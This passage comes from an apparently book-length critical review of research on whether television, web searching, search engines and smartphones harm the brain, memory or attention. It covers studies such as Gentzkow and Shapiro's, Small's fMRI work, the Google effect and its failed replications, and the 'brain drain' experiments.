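The 147 or so children who watched no television as toddlers scored 1.08 points higher than the middle group, a worse result than that of children who watched for four hours a day. Murray and colleagues checked their findings by repeating the analysis with an outcome that viewing time should hardly affect, how kind and helpful the child was. The children who watched nothing scored worse on that as well, which suggests that their families were unusual in some way that the survey had missed. The heavy viewers were no less kind than other children, so their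 result passed the check.

The evidence is still some way from proof. The same parents reported both the viewing and the behaviour, and nobody had measured ADHD symptoms before age three, so toddlers who were already restless could again have been the ones who watched more.

Short experiments avoid this problem because researchers can decide who watches what. In 2011 Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson randomly assigned four-year-olds to spend nine minutes watching a fast-paced cartoon, watching a slower educational programme, or drawing. The children who watched the fast cartoon did worse immediately afterwards on tasks that needed self-control and concentration. So television can probably affect a small child's attention for a few minutes. The experiment did not test whether watching such cartoons for years has a lasting effect.

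### When television came to town

The American government accidentally created something close to a randomised study of growing up without television. In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licences for new stations because signals from neighbouring cities were interfering with each other. The freeze lasted until April 1952, so some cities had television years before others.

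In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used this delay to study over 300,000 pupils who sat standardised tests in 1965. In a city that got television in 1948, pupils of every age in the study had it throughout early childhood. In a city that got it in 1954, the youngest pupils (born in 1954) always had it, but the oldest (born in 1948) had none until they were six. If early television harms the mind, the oldest pupils should do better, relative to the youngest, in the second city than in the first. Comparing age groups within each city also removes the effect of fixed differences between cities, such as better schools.

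The oldest pupils had no such advantage. Each additional year of television before about age seven raised average test scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, which is less than half a point on an IQ scale. The estimates were most positive for reading and general knowledge.

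The average combines different results for different families. Television appeared to help children whose parents were unlikely to have read to them much, while the estimate for those with the most attentive parents was slightly negative, though it could easily have been zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this by what television replaces. An hour of *I Love Lucy* may teach some English to a child who would otherwise have been doing very little, but it may not if it replaces a bedtime story.

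They also showed how badly ordinary correlations can mislead. In the same data, pupils who watched more television had higher scores when the researchers adjusted for family background but not wealth, and lower scores when they adjusted for wealth but not background. Both results were statistically significant.

The study is limited because it measured test scores rather than attention, left out viewing before age two, and covered only 1950s programmes. A defender of the 2004 study could also fairly say that modern television is faster. But if early viewing seriously and permanently damaged children's concentration, at least some of the damage should show in a reading test ten years later.

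### Scans of children who watched more

Unlike these studies of attention and test scores, *The Impact of Television Viewing on Brain Structures*, by Takeuchi, Taki and colleagues, used structural MRI to examine the brain. The researchers scanned 276 Japanese children and teenagers aged 5 to 18, asked them how much television they watched on weekdays, and scanned 216 of them again about three years later.

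Those who watched more television had more grey matter at the very front of the brain, and grey matter there increased more (or shrank less) between the scans. Their verbal IQ was lower at the start, and over the three years the change in verbal IQ was about a point and a half worse for each extra daily hour of television. The change in overall IQ was not significantly linked to viewing.

Having more grey matter may not be a benefit. Takeuchi told Science News, in *TV linked with brain changes in kids*, that these areas need pruning during childhood to work efficiently, and compared grey matter to body weight, which can be muscle or fat. The pruning explanation is possible, since the cortex does get thinner as teenagers mature. But it means the scan adds very little evidence of harm, because someone would surely have called it damage if the heavy viewers had less grey matter too. The only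 reason to call the difference bad is the children's verbal IQ.

Takeuchi and colleagues raise most of the difficulties themselves. They note that most earlier studies had linked higher intelligence to more grey matter around this area, not less, and that surgeons can cut into it without much effect on measured intelligence. The other brain differences were inconsistent. Heavy viewers had more grey matter in visual areas at the first scan but no extra growth there afterwards. Two other areas showed extra growth but no difference at the first scan.

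The researchers adjusted for age, family income and parents' education, but children who dislike reading may watch more television and also fall behind in vocabulary. The second scan doesn't rule that out, because a child who disliked reading at the first scan probably still disliked it at the second. BrainFacts nevertheless stated cause and effect in its headline, *Watching TV Alters Childrens Brain Structure and Lowers IQ*. Much larger scan studies of children's screen use have followed.

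### A verdict on each claim

The claim about passive brain waves fails at all four steps except perhaps causation. A study of one secretary can't show that a difference is real for people in general. If it is real, the medium presumably caused it, since the same woman both read and watched, although the cause may simply have been her eye movements. But Krugman did not test whether the slow waves outlasted the commercials, or whether the woman thought less well afterwards. Critics inferred harm by assuming that alpha waves mean the mind is switched off.

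The claim about attention is better than the one about brain waves, mainly because it starts from something parents and teachers care about. The survey evidence from 2004 is too fragile to support it. The British evidence suggests a small but real difference between children who watch more than three hours a day and those who watch less, and television might be part of the cause. It is hard to tell whether the difference lasts, because a child who watches a lot at three probably still does at five or seven, so a late rating may reflect recent viewing. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no lasting harm to test scores, and they largely avoided this problem because pupils in cities that got television late watched about as much in 1965 as everyone else.

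As for rewiring, none of these studies measured both brains and attention. Takeuchi and colleagues measured brains, and the other studies measured attention. Murray and colleagues recommend trials that reduce heavy viewing among preschool children. Such a trial could test whether the children become less restless, and it would not require brain scans.

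## Brain scans of people searching the web

Critics of television worried that it left the brain idle. When people later worried about the web's effect on the brain, the best-known evidence came from scans in which experienced users' brains looked unusually active.

Gary Small and colleagues (2009), in *Your Brain on Google*, used fMRI to scan 24 people aged 55 to 76 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Twelve had plenty of experience with search engines and twelve had very little. The groups were similar in average age and education. (The 2025 EEG study of essay writing with ChatGPT has a very similar title.)

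### A search engine inside a scanner

A computer does not fit inside an MRI machine, so volunteers wore goggles that showed them web pages and pressed a small keypad with one finger to choose where to go next. *Your iBrain*, a *Scientific American* article that Small co-wrote, describes this equipment. The volunteers searched for information on topics such as the health benefits of chocolate or a trip to the Galápagos. For comparison, they also read text laid out like the pages of a printed book.

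The two groups' brain activity was similar in strength and extent while they read. The novices' activity looked much the same when they searched, but the experienced users showed activity in additional areas, including some at the front of the brain that the researchers linked to decisions and complex reasoning. The experienced group had 21,782 active voxels during the search, about 2.5 times the novices' 8,646.

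That ratio compares the number of cubes, or voxels, where the signal passed a statistical threshold. It doesn't mean that one group's brains worked two and a half times as hard. Researchers usually count a voxel as active in a group if the average rise in signal is large compared with its standard error, which is the spread between people divided by the square root of the number of people. Suppose the signal in one voxel rises by 0.5 per cent on average in both groups of twelve. If the experienced users all search in much the same way, the spread might be 0.5, and the average is about 3.5 times its standard error. If some novices search well and others are lost, the spread might be 0.8, and the average is only about 2.2 times its standard error. With a threshold of 3, the voxel counts as active only in the experienced group, although the average rise is the same in both.

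Small said in UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds that searching the Internet increases brain function*, that the novices might not have quite grasped the strategies a search needs. If so, the researchers were partly comparing people who were searching with people who were trying to work out how to search.

The comparison also could not show that years of searching had caused the difference, because the study was cross-sectional. By 2008 the researchers had trouble finding people who had never used a computer, so those who had stayed away from the web were probably unusual in other ways. They may have had different jobs, less curiosity about gadgets or worse health, and matching the groups on age and education would not remove such differences. Small and colleagues called the study exploratory and wrote only that experience with searching "may alter" the brain's responses.

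### Exercise or overload

The press release was less cautious. Its headline was that searching increases brain function, and Small said in the release that searching "appears to enhance brain circuitry in older adults". His team had measured patterns of brain activity but had not tested memory or reasoning. The release also mentioned Small's new book, *iBrain*, which came out the same day.

Small's writing for the public was much gloomier in places. In Scientific American, he and his co-author warned that the circuits for traditional ways of learning were being neglected as young people's brains wired up for rapid searching, and that long hours online could lead to "techno-brain burnout". The scientific paper's discussion section called the results encouraging for older adults, but also raised the possibility that constant use of such technologies could impair attention or become addictive.

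Carr took the gloomier view in *The Shallows*. He accepted that searching might keep older people sharp, as crosswords might, but argued that readers on the web must keep deciding whether to click on links, which leaves less of the brain's capacity for understanding the text. He wrote that the frontal activity in the scans helped explain why deep reading is so hard online, where brains become "not only exercised but overtaxed". He told The Sun Magazine that brains "literally become overloaded".

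This is reverse inference again, since the front of the brain is also active when people solve problems comfortably. It also fits the results badly, because only the experienced users had the extra activity. If the activity meant overload, they would have been more overloaded than novices struggling with an unfamiliar task, which is hard to believe.

Other writers used the same scans against Carr. In a review of *The Shallows* quoted by ITBusiness.ca, Jonah Lehrer pointed out that the active area supports selective attention and deliberate analysis, abilities Carr thought the internet was destroying. He concluded that Google was "exercising the very mental muscles that make us smarter". Lehrer's inference is no safer than Carr's. In a more careful review, Joy Lo Dico (2010) described the UCLA research as central to Carr's argument about the brain, but found the evidence that searching makes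 the areas for long-term memory less active "rather thin".

Holt made a better objection in the London Review of Books, pointing out that the two groups' brains had looked alike when they read ordinary text, which is where damage to reading should appear. This is only modest evidence that the web is harmless, because everyone in the study had read books for decades before the web existed, and people with similar scans may still differ in how much they understand. But it is more relevant to Carr's worry than the scans taken during searches.

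Newspapers applied the research to young people, although the youngest person in the study was 55. The Globe and Mail ran the headline "Texting May Rewire Young Brains", and the Seattle Times reported that digital gains were changing our brains, "Especially Young Ones".

These opposite readings were possible because brain activity is not inherently good or bad. *Does Google Make Us Smarter?*, a post on Georgetown University's Gnovis Blog, objected to treating the brain like a car engine, in which more noise means more power. Experts often show less activity than beginners on mathematical tasks, and experienced meditators show less than novices. Critics of television had treated low brain activity as a sign of harm, and Carr treated high activity the same way. If nobody states in advance which pattern would be healthy, either one can be presented as evidence of harm.

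The blog's author suggested giving both groups tests of mental ability instead. Carr had better evidence than the scans, from tests of reading. In a 2001 experiment, 70 people read a short story by Elizabeth Bowen either as plain text or with links. Three-quarters of those with links said they had trouble following it, compared with one in ten of the others. In a 2007 experiment, over a hundred people read a presentation about Mali, some of them with a video playing in a window beside the text. Those with text alone answered an average of 7.04 out of ten questions correctly, compared with 5.98 for those with the video.

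Holt noted that other studies had failed to confirm that links harm memory for a text. Even if links do harm it, these experiments tested people while the distraction was in front of them. The results suggest that it is hard to read carefully on a page full of links and videos, but a person may still read perfectly well when the links are gone.

### Five hours on the internet

In Scientific American, Small and his co-author described a UCLA experiment in which volunteers searched the web for an hour a day for five days between two brain scans. In the first scan, experienced users showed activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps people make decisions and hold information in mind, while novices showed little or none. In the second scan, the novices showed it too. Small and his co-author concluded, "Five hours on the Internet, and these participants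 had already rewired their brains."

The article describes an experiment with six people, three novices and three experienced users. But in *The Shallows*, Carr attributed the five-day result to the study of 24 people and called it the most remarkable part of that experiment. Holt repeated the mistake while arguing against him.

The researchers did run a larger version. According to Psychiatric Times' *Internet Use Stimulates Brain Function in Seniors*, they had asked participants in the 2009 study to practise and return for a second scan. Small's team presented results at a conference that October, and UCLA Health announced them in *First-time Internet users find boost in brain function after just one week* (2009). The 24 volunteers, now aged 55 to 78, searched at home for an hour a day on seven days over two weeks. At the second scan, when they searched for new topics, the novices showed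 extra activity in two frontal areas, and their overall pattern closely resembled that of the experienced users. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that two weeks online had "revved up" the novices' brain function.

Practice may well have caused this change, since people who learn to do something usually do it differently. But the announcement mentions no group of novices scanned twice without practising in between. Anyone entering the scanner a second time is already used to the noise, goggles and keypad, and that alone could make a simulated search go better.

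The speed of the change also weakens the case for lasting harm. Holt compared it with experiments in which sighted people wore a blindfold for a week. Brain areas that normally handle vision began to respond to touch, but went back to normal within a day of removing the blindfold. Nobody reported scanning the UCLA novices after a month without the web, so it is unknown whether their brain activity would also have gone back to normal.

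### Six days of search training

Guangheng Dong's laboratory at Zhejiang Normal University in China later studied search training in students. Each day for six days, the students spent at least an hour using a search engine to answer 80 questions, and the researchers paid them according to how many they got right. Three papers on this training have rather different conclusions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines*, reported on the 31 of 40 students who finished their study. Before each scan, the students looked up and memorised the answers to 40 obscure questions. During the scan, the researchers mixed in ten questions that the students had never seen. After the training, these new questions produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in monitoring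 one's own behaviour. The students' average rating of their urge to search also rose from 3.66 to 4.48.

Wang and colleagues argued that these areas help control impulses, that more activity meant more effort at control, and that more effort at control meant a stronger urge to search. They concluded that six days of training had made people dependent on search engines. At UCLA, activity in the same prefrontal area had been a sign of better brain function. (Activity in the insula, the area that Lindstrom linked to love, fell after the training, and the researchers said that they could not explain it.)

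The students' own ratings are better evidence than this chain of inferences, and their urge to search may really have increased. But the study had no comparison group, and students who had just been paid to look up 480 answers might have guessed what the researchers expected. It is also sensible to want to look up a fact you don't know, such as the age of the first animal in space. To show dependence, the researchers would have needed to find that students searched for answers they could have remembered or worked out, or that they had become worse at remembering or working out answers.

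In a second paper, *Short-Term Internet-Search Training Is Associated with Increased Fractional Anisotropy*, Dong, Li and Potenza (2017) found what looked like a benefit. They used a form of MRI that tracks how water moves in the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, and fractional anisotropy is a score for how strongly the movement favours one direction. Among the 43 students trained in internet search, the score rose in a bundle of fibres that other research had linked to spatial working memory, the ability to keep locations in mind. It did not measurably change in 16 students who used a computer for other activities, such as reading news or playing games.

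Dong and colleagues had also predicted a decline in connections that serve memory for facts, but did not find one. They concluded that the training improved spatial working memory, but reported no test of it. They acknowledged that the brain changes did not correlate significantly with the students' behaviour. Including a comparison group was an improvement on the other studies, but the group was small, and the researchers could not control what either group did for the rest of the day.

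The third paper's conclusion was more pessimistic. For *Internet Search Alters Intra- and Inter-regional Synchronization in the Temporal Gyrus*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018) scanned 42 students at rest before and after the training. Activity became less synchronised within parts of the temporal and frontal lobes, and connectivity fell between the temporal lobe and a nearby area involved in memory. Liu and colleagues suggested that the students were relying less on long-term memory, but said this interpretation was uncertain. They had no behavioural data to support it, and they had cancelled the comparison group to save time and money.

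These papers are also less independent than they look. The trained students in the second and third papers have the same average age and nearly the same numbers of men and women, so many of them may be the same people. All three groups of students already used search engines regularly, so the training gave them more practice at a familiar activity. All three papers cite Small's 2009 study as showing the effects of a few days' training, although that study compared the two groups without training anyone.

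These experiments suggest that a week of intensive searching may change some brain measurements, but it is still unknown whether it made the students better or worse at remembering anything.

### Digital dementia

Some people make a much larger claim, that a lifetime of using digital technology weakens the mind. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, call this the "digital dementia" hypothesis. They contrast it with a more hopeful hypothesis, "technological reserve", in which technology encourages habits that preserve mental abilities. Researchers can now begin to test these hypotheses because the first generation to take up computers has reached the age at which dementia becomes common.

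Benge and Scullin's meta-analysis combined the results of 57 studies, with 411,430 adults over 50 between them, according to HealthDay's *Digital technology linked to lower rates of cognitive decline* (2025). People who used digital technology had a 58 per cent lower risk of cognitive impairment, meaning problems with memory or thinking beyond those of normal ageing, ScienceAlert reports. In studies that followed people over time, the hazard ratio was 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.84), according to the medical reference service epocrates. This means that, at any given time, technology users were declining at about three-quarters of the rate of non-users. The link remained after adjustment for wealth, health and other background factors, and when Benge and Scullin used only the best studies.

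This result would be very surprising if technology caused dementia on a large scale. But it does not establish that technology protects anyone. A statement from UT Austin, Benge's university, went further and said that using technology "appears to benefit cognitive health". All the studies were observational, so cognitive decline could instead be reducing technology use. Using a new phone or a banking website takes memory and patience, and people whose memory is starting to fail may give up or never begin.

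Reverse causation could produce a gap of about this size even if technology had no effect on the mind. For example, a group of 1,000 older people might include 100 with cognitive impairment. If 70 per cent of the healthy people use computers but only half of the impaired people do, there are 680 users, 50 of them impaired, and 320 non-users, also with 50 impaired. The risk is 7 per cent among users and 16 per cent among non-users. Someone who saw only these figures might think that computers cut the risk by more than half.

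Following people over time helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because mild decline can begin years before a test detects it. Adjusting for education and health also misses much of the reason some 70-year-olds are keener on computers than others. Brain scan studies have the same problem. *The Effect of Overcoming the Digital Divide on Middle Frontal Gyrus Atrophy* reports that older adults who used digital technology lost grey matter more slowly in part of the frontal lobe, but its conclusion includes the caveat that people with better mental abilities may have been more likely to take up technology.

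Such selection could also hide a small harm, if the people who took up technology were sharp enough to outperform non-users despite it. The people in these studies also grew up without the web, so their results can't show what it does to someone who has used it since age five. To learn more, researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of a large group of older non-users to use the internet, then test everyone's memory several years later.

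## Search engines and "digital amnesia"

An everyday worry about search engines is that people of any age no longer remember things because they can look them up. Psychologists call this the Google effect, the reported tendency to remember information less well when people expect to be able to look it up. The evidence comes mostly from memory tests, which at least measure the ability in question.

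According to a news report in Science (2011), the research began when Betsy Sparrow, then a graduate student at Harvard, was watching the old film *Gaslight* and could not remember the name of the young actress playing the maid. She looked it up on her phone (it was Angela Lansbury) and wondered how people had managed before the internet. Her supervisor, Daniel Wegner, had a theory that couples divide up what they need to remember. A husband may leave important dates to his wife, while she leaves the names of distant friends to him. Wegner called this transactive memory, and Sparrow suspected that people now relied on the internet in the same way.

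### Coloured words and typed facts

In 2011 Sparrow, Wegner and Jenny Liu published four experiments on this idea. The first tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to indicate whether each word they saw was red or blue, while keeping a six-digit number in mind. This is a version of the Stroop task, in which people take longer to identify a word's colour if the word is already on their mind, because it distracts them. After hard questions, the students responded more slowly to words such as "Google" than to words such as "Nike", as if they already wanted to look up the answers.

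The other three experiments tested memory. In the second, students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, for instance that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told half the students that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could remember. The students who expected the computer to erase the statements remembered more.

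In the third experiment, the researchers told the students after each statement whether the computer had saved or erased it. Later they showed the students a list with some statements altered and asked them to spot the changes. The students did best on statements they thought the computer had erased.

In the fourth experiment, the computer supposedly saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "Facts" and "Items". The students remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. Sparrow told Science that this ability to find information surprised her more than people's reliance on information they had not memorised.

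The comparison in the fourth experiment was not quite fair. The question "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?" reminds the student of the ostrich, and a guess will be right one time in six. Writing down the statements from memory on a blank page is much harder. *Internet use, users, and cognition* (2023) repeated the comparison and found no significant difference between memory for statements and memory for folders.

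None of the four experiments measured the brain. They didn't involve the internet either, as the British Psychological Society pointed out, and students might have forgotten just as much after writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend. The psychologist Roddy Roediger, who found the study convincing, told Science that the habit was much older than Google and that he had looked things up in encyclopedias as a student.

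The headlines were bolder. Columbia News, from Sparrow's new university, announced the research under the headline "Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google", and Harvard Magazine, the alumni magazine of Wegner's university, ran "Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function". But nobody had compared the students with people from before the age of Google. In 2013 Scientific American published an article by Wegner and Adrian Ward under the headline "How Google Is Changing Your Brain".

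### A slogan from a security company

The phrase "digital amnesia" came from the security company Kaspersky Lab, not from this research. The company introduced it in 2015 as a name for forgetting information that people trust a digital device to store for them. For its report *The Rise and Impact of Digital Amnesia*, a market research firm surveyed 6,000 consumers about how they used their devices to remember things. A survey like this can show what people believe about their memory, but it doesn't test their memory.

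Kaspersky Lab, which sells security software, also asked in its surveys whether people used antivirus software and backed up their devices, according to McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*. Kaspersky's *UK Reliance on Digital Devices Triggers an Adaptation in Human Behaviour* called people's worries about relying on devices "well justified", because 58 per cent used no antivirus software and only 29 per cent made backups. The McGill article compares this to a vitamin company that commissions a survey and announces that most people do not take a daily multivitamin.

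Kaspersky Lab's *The more we forget, the more creative we become* (2016) now described digital amnesia as a "significant business benefit", because 46 per cent of the professionals in a survey said that having more details to remember made them less creative.

Some researchers have adopted the phrase "digital amnesia." *Prevalence of digital amnesia, somatic symptoms and sleep disorders among youth* (2022) examines how common it is, alongside bodily complaints and poor sleep, which makes it sound like a medical condition. But people with amnesia lose memories they had or cannot form new ones. Someone who doesn't know a friend's phone number because it is stored in a phone could learn it in a couple of minutes. Kathryn Mills, a neuroscientist at University College London, made the sensible point in Kaspersky Lab's *Americans face digital amnesia as connected devices are increasingly trusted*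 that forgetting becomes unhelpful when people lose information they need to remember.

### Repeating the colour task

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. When a paper contained several experiments, they usually chose the first one with a significant result, so they repeated only the colour task from Sparrow's experiments. They tested 104 people, found no significant effect, and then tested more, for a total of 234.

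After hard questions, people were still not significantly slower to respond to computer words than to other words (p = 0.45). If hard questions had no such effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 45 per cent of the time. The estimated effect was about 14 per cent of the original size. With 234 people, the researchers had about an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen of the 21 experiments replicated, but the colour task did not.

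The replication was not an exact copy. Sparrow and Liu had not responded to requests for their materials, and Wegner had died in 2013, so the researchers wrote their own software. After the results came out, Sparrow objected that the original students had memorised a new six-digit number for every word, while the new participants kept one number in mind for a whole block. She also objected to showing the same words more than once, and to using a list of computer words from 2006, which included "modem". Camerer and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted only the first 24 responses in each block. They thought it implausible that the six-digit numbers explained the failure to replicate, but could not rule it out.

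Hesselmann (2020) addressed all three objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. Participants in Berlin memorised a new number for every word and saw each word only once. The new list included "Spotify", "WhatsApp" and "hotspot", and 31 other people had confirmed that the words made them think of the internet.

People may respond more slowly to computer words than to other words simply because computer words are rarer in print, whatever questions they have just answered. The result therefore depends on whether that gap is wider after hard questions than after easy ones, as it should be if hard questions make people think of Google.

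| Average response time (milliseconds) | Computer words | Other words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After easy questions | 901 | 830 | 71 |
| After hard questions | 821 | 825 | −4 |

In Hesselmann's data, the gap was 75 milliseconds narrower after hard questions, the opposite of the prediction, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. The Bayes factor was about 5 in favour of no effect, so someone who had thought the effect as likely as not should now give it about one chance in six. This is moderate evidence, and the data were noisy. Leaving out unusually fast and slow responses reversed the difference, which was still not significant, and reduced the Bayes factor to 3.7.

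Hesselmann also found problems with the original statistics. The main result compared response times for only four words, "Google" and "Yahoo" with "Target" and "Nike", and the 2011 paper gave no clear reason for choosing them. The response time for each word came from a single trial, so one lapse of attention could matter a lot. Researchers who choose a few words from a longer list after seeing such noisy data can easily find an effect that isn't there.

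People may still think of Google when they don't know something. When Hesselmann asked participants about this, 57 of the 78 who answered said they would normally look up a hard question online. Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they want to search than measuring how slowly they name a colour.

FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 paper and marks it as failed. That is a fair description of the 2018 result for the colour task, but readers could think the whole paper had failed. The experiments on saved and erased facts tested a different idea.

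### Trusting the computer

KQED reports that many other researchers, in a discussion around one conference, said they had tried those experiments and also failed to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information.

Schooler and Storm, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a likely explanation in 2021. According to The Hechinger Report, they added a practice quiz in which people could refer to the trivia they had saved. When people found in practice that the computer saved files reliably, they later remembered erased facts better than saved ones, but there was no sign of a difference when they found that saving was unreliable. In a second experiment, with a reliable computer, the Google effect appeared again across ten topics.

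Trust in the computer should matter, because relying on it to store a fact is sensible only if the fact will still be there later. Someone whose phone keeps losing shopping lists will start memorising them, whether or not the phone shows that a list has been saved.

Students in psychology experiments have another reason to be suspicious, since psychologists sometimes mislead them. In Sparrow's second experiment, some students were told the computer would save their notes but then had to take the memory test without them. Wegner told Harvard Magazine that people become part of the system and "end up trusting it". After years of successful searches, people probably trust Google more than an unfamiliar laboratory computer, so some experiments may underestimate how much people rely on search engines instead of their own memory in daily life.

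### Taking the aid away

Saving a fact to avoid having to remember it is an example of cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head, such as a list or a search engine, to reduce mental work. Researchers can study how offloading affects memory by letting people rely on an aid and then testing them without it.

Psychologists have tested the effects of offloading with lists of words. People who expected to have an aid in the final test, and then had to manage without it, remembered fewer words than people who had expected to rely on their own memory. Normally, people remember the first few words of a list well, partly because they keep repeating them to themselves, and the last few because they have only just seen them. Those who expected the aid lost some of the advantage for the first words but kept it for the last ones. They also still remembered words that stood out from the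 rest. So the loss was mainly in memory that depends on deliberate effort. Findings have varied between studies, but this pattern is hard to explain if offloading weakens all kinds of memory.

People show a similar pattern without any technology. In experiments on directed forgetting, people later remember less of what researchers told them they could forget just after they saw it. *Responsible remembering* describes a version in which participants see an item and then learn whether they or an imaginary friend must remember it. If the friend must, it makes sense for participants to stop rehearsing the item and save the effort for something else.

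Experiments in which people choose what to offload are harder to interpret. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants could save word pairs to get hints later. When the hints were unavailable, they remembered the unsaved pairs better. They may have put less effort into learning the pairs they saved, or saved the difficult pairs, and the experiments could not show which. Surveys of phone users have the same problem, because people with poor memories have good reason to write more things down.

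Offloading can also help memory. Storm and Stone asked students to study a list of words, File A, and then either save or close it before studying File B. Students remembered more of File B when they had saved File A, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. A second experiment with 48 students found the same benefit, but not when the researchers warned them that the saved file might not be there later. Saving also didn't help when File A contained too little to interfere with learning File B. These results fit the idea that saving a file lets people stop thinking about it.

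*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated the benefit of saving and found it for movements as well as words. In one of its three experiments, people also remembered the saved words less well. A person who saves a file may therefore remember less of it but more of the next one, and that improvement would be hard to explain if saving simply damaged memory.

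### An average of unlike things

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants in total, and found a moderate average effect. This average is weaker support for the Google effect than it seems, because the studies measured very different things. Besides Sparrow's experiments, they included research on smartphone memory training for older adults and on whether students understand a text better on paper or on a screen.

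The effect sizes varied just as much, from −0.85 to 4.38. Gong and Yang used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Men and women differ in average height by roughly two standard deviations, so an effect of 4.38 on memory would be astonishing. An average of such different results doesn't estimate how much people forget when they expect to look something up.

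Gong and Yang also suggested that internet use may change the brain's structure, which then leads people to misjudge what they remember and what they have stored online. Their own analysis gives this little support. For the studies they classed as using physiological measurements, such as EEG or fMRI, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 2.13, which is consistent with no effect. One of those studies was the experiment from Dong's laboratory on six days of search training, which had no comparison group. Another was about whether searching the internet makes people overestimate their knowledge.

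### Forgetting on purpose, more or less

The finding about the Google effect that has held up best is that people remember less of what they expect to find again, at least when they trust the place where they saved it. This reflects a choice about what to store rather than a weaker memory. The students who thought the computer would erase their notes also used search engines, yet they remembered more when they had a reason to. If using search engines had caused anything like amnesia, telling them that a file would disappear should not have helped.

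"Choice" may be slightly too strong a word. *Internet use, users, and cognition* found that people remembered erased statements better than saved ones whether or not the researchers had told them to remember. So people may have a general habit of not bothering to remember what a computer will keep, and probably don't decide about each fact separately. In schools, telling pupils to memorise their notes might therefore do less good than telling them they won't have the notes in the exam.

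The habit also has drawbacks. People who leave everything to a phone are stuck when the battery dies. More seriously, people use what they already know to understand new things. Someone who remembers nothing about the French Revolution will get less out of a book about it, and may not know what to search for. But that person can still learn the missing facts.

None of these experiments tested whether years of relying on search engines weaken memory itself. Carr's argument about practice could apply here if memory needs exercise to stay in good condition. To test this, researchers could ask a random half of a large group to avoid search engines for several months, then give everyone the same new material to learn and convince them that no notes or searches will be available later. If the people who had kept searching still learned less, it would be fair to say their memory had become weaker.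 A similar warning would also help in testing people who cannot quote from an essay they wrote with ChatGPT, since they may never have tried to remember it.

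## Smartphones, "brain drain" and attention

Adrian Ward, who had written with Wegner about Google and the brain, later studied whether a phone can affect people's thinking while they are not using it. *Brain Drain* (Ward, Duke and colleagues, 2017) reported that students did worse on demanding tests when their own phone lay silent on the desk than when it was in another room.

"Brain drain" refers to lower test scores and a theory about them. According to the theory, people have a limited supply of attention and use some of it to stop themselves attending to the phone. UT Austin's press release, *The Mere Presence of Your Smartphone Reduces Brain Power, Study Shows*, quotes Ward as saying that the effort of not thinking about something "uses up some of your limited cognitive resources". The researchers did not measure anyone's brain, although the name suggests a claim about neural harm.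 Lindstrom, by contrast, had scanned people's brains before inferring love from activity in the insula.

### A silent phone on the desk

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 520 students to three groups. One group put their phones face down on the desk, another kept them in a pocket or bag, and the third left them in the lobby with their other belongings. All the phones were on silent, with vibration turned off.

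The students then took two tests. In the operation span task, they had to solve sums while remembering a series of letters. This measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it or doing something else. In Raven's matrices, they had to choose the piece that completes a pattern, which measures how well people solve unfamiliar problems.

Students with phones on the desk did worst on both tests, and those with phones in the lobby did best. The pocket-or-bag group scored in between, not significantly different from either. Phone location accounted for 1.4 per cent of the variation in operation span scores and 1.5 per cent in matrices scores, leaving out variation due to other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared). If the three groups were equally large and evenly spaced in their scores, 1.4 per cent would correspond to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations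 between the desk and lobby groups. A random student from the lobby group would then outscore a random student from the desk group about 58 per cent of the time.

The second experiment, with 275 students, repeated the operation span task. This time the phones on the desk lay face up, and half the students in each group switched theirs off completely. The phone's location accounted for 2.6 per cent of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Switching the phone off made no difference, so the students were probably not just waiting for messages.

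Phone location had no effect on a test of sustained attention, in which students responded quickly to some targets and held back from responding to others. Ward and colleagues had predicted this because they thought students would manage to keep their attention on the task but have less attention left for difficult thinking. The effect on working memory appeared only in students with average or high scores for phone dependence, although that result came from an exploratory questionnaire.

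The instructions may have been a problem. The researchers told students in the desk group to bring in their phones "for use in a later study", which gave them a reason to keep their phones in mind that the other students did not have. However, when the researchers asked students in the first experiment how often they had thought about their phones, the most common answer in every group was "not at all".

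Even if the effect is as large as these experiments suggest, it is a distraction rather than an injury, because the students who did best also owned smartphones and had just left them in the lobby.

### Repeating the experiment

Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated the second experiment with the same tasks and the same six combinations of phone location and power. They had preregistered the study. Phone location made no difference to either working memory or sustained attention. (FORRT's *Brain Drain*, an entry in the online record that also covers the Google effect, lists two failed replications, but they appear to be an earlier and a later version of this one study.)

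One failed replication could be due to chance, so it helps to look at averages over many experiments. Three teams have calculated such averages, and their results seem at first to disagree.

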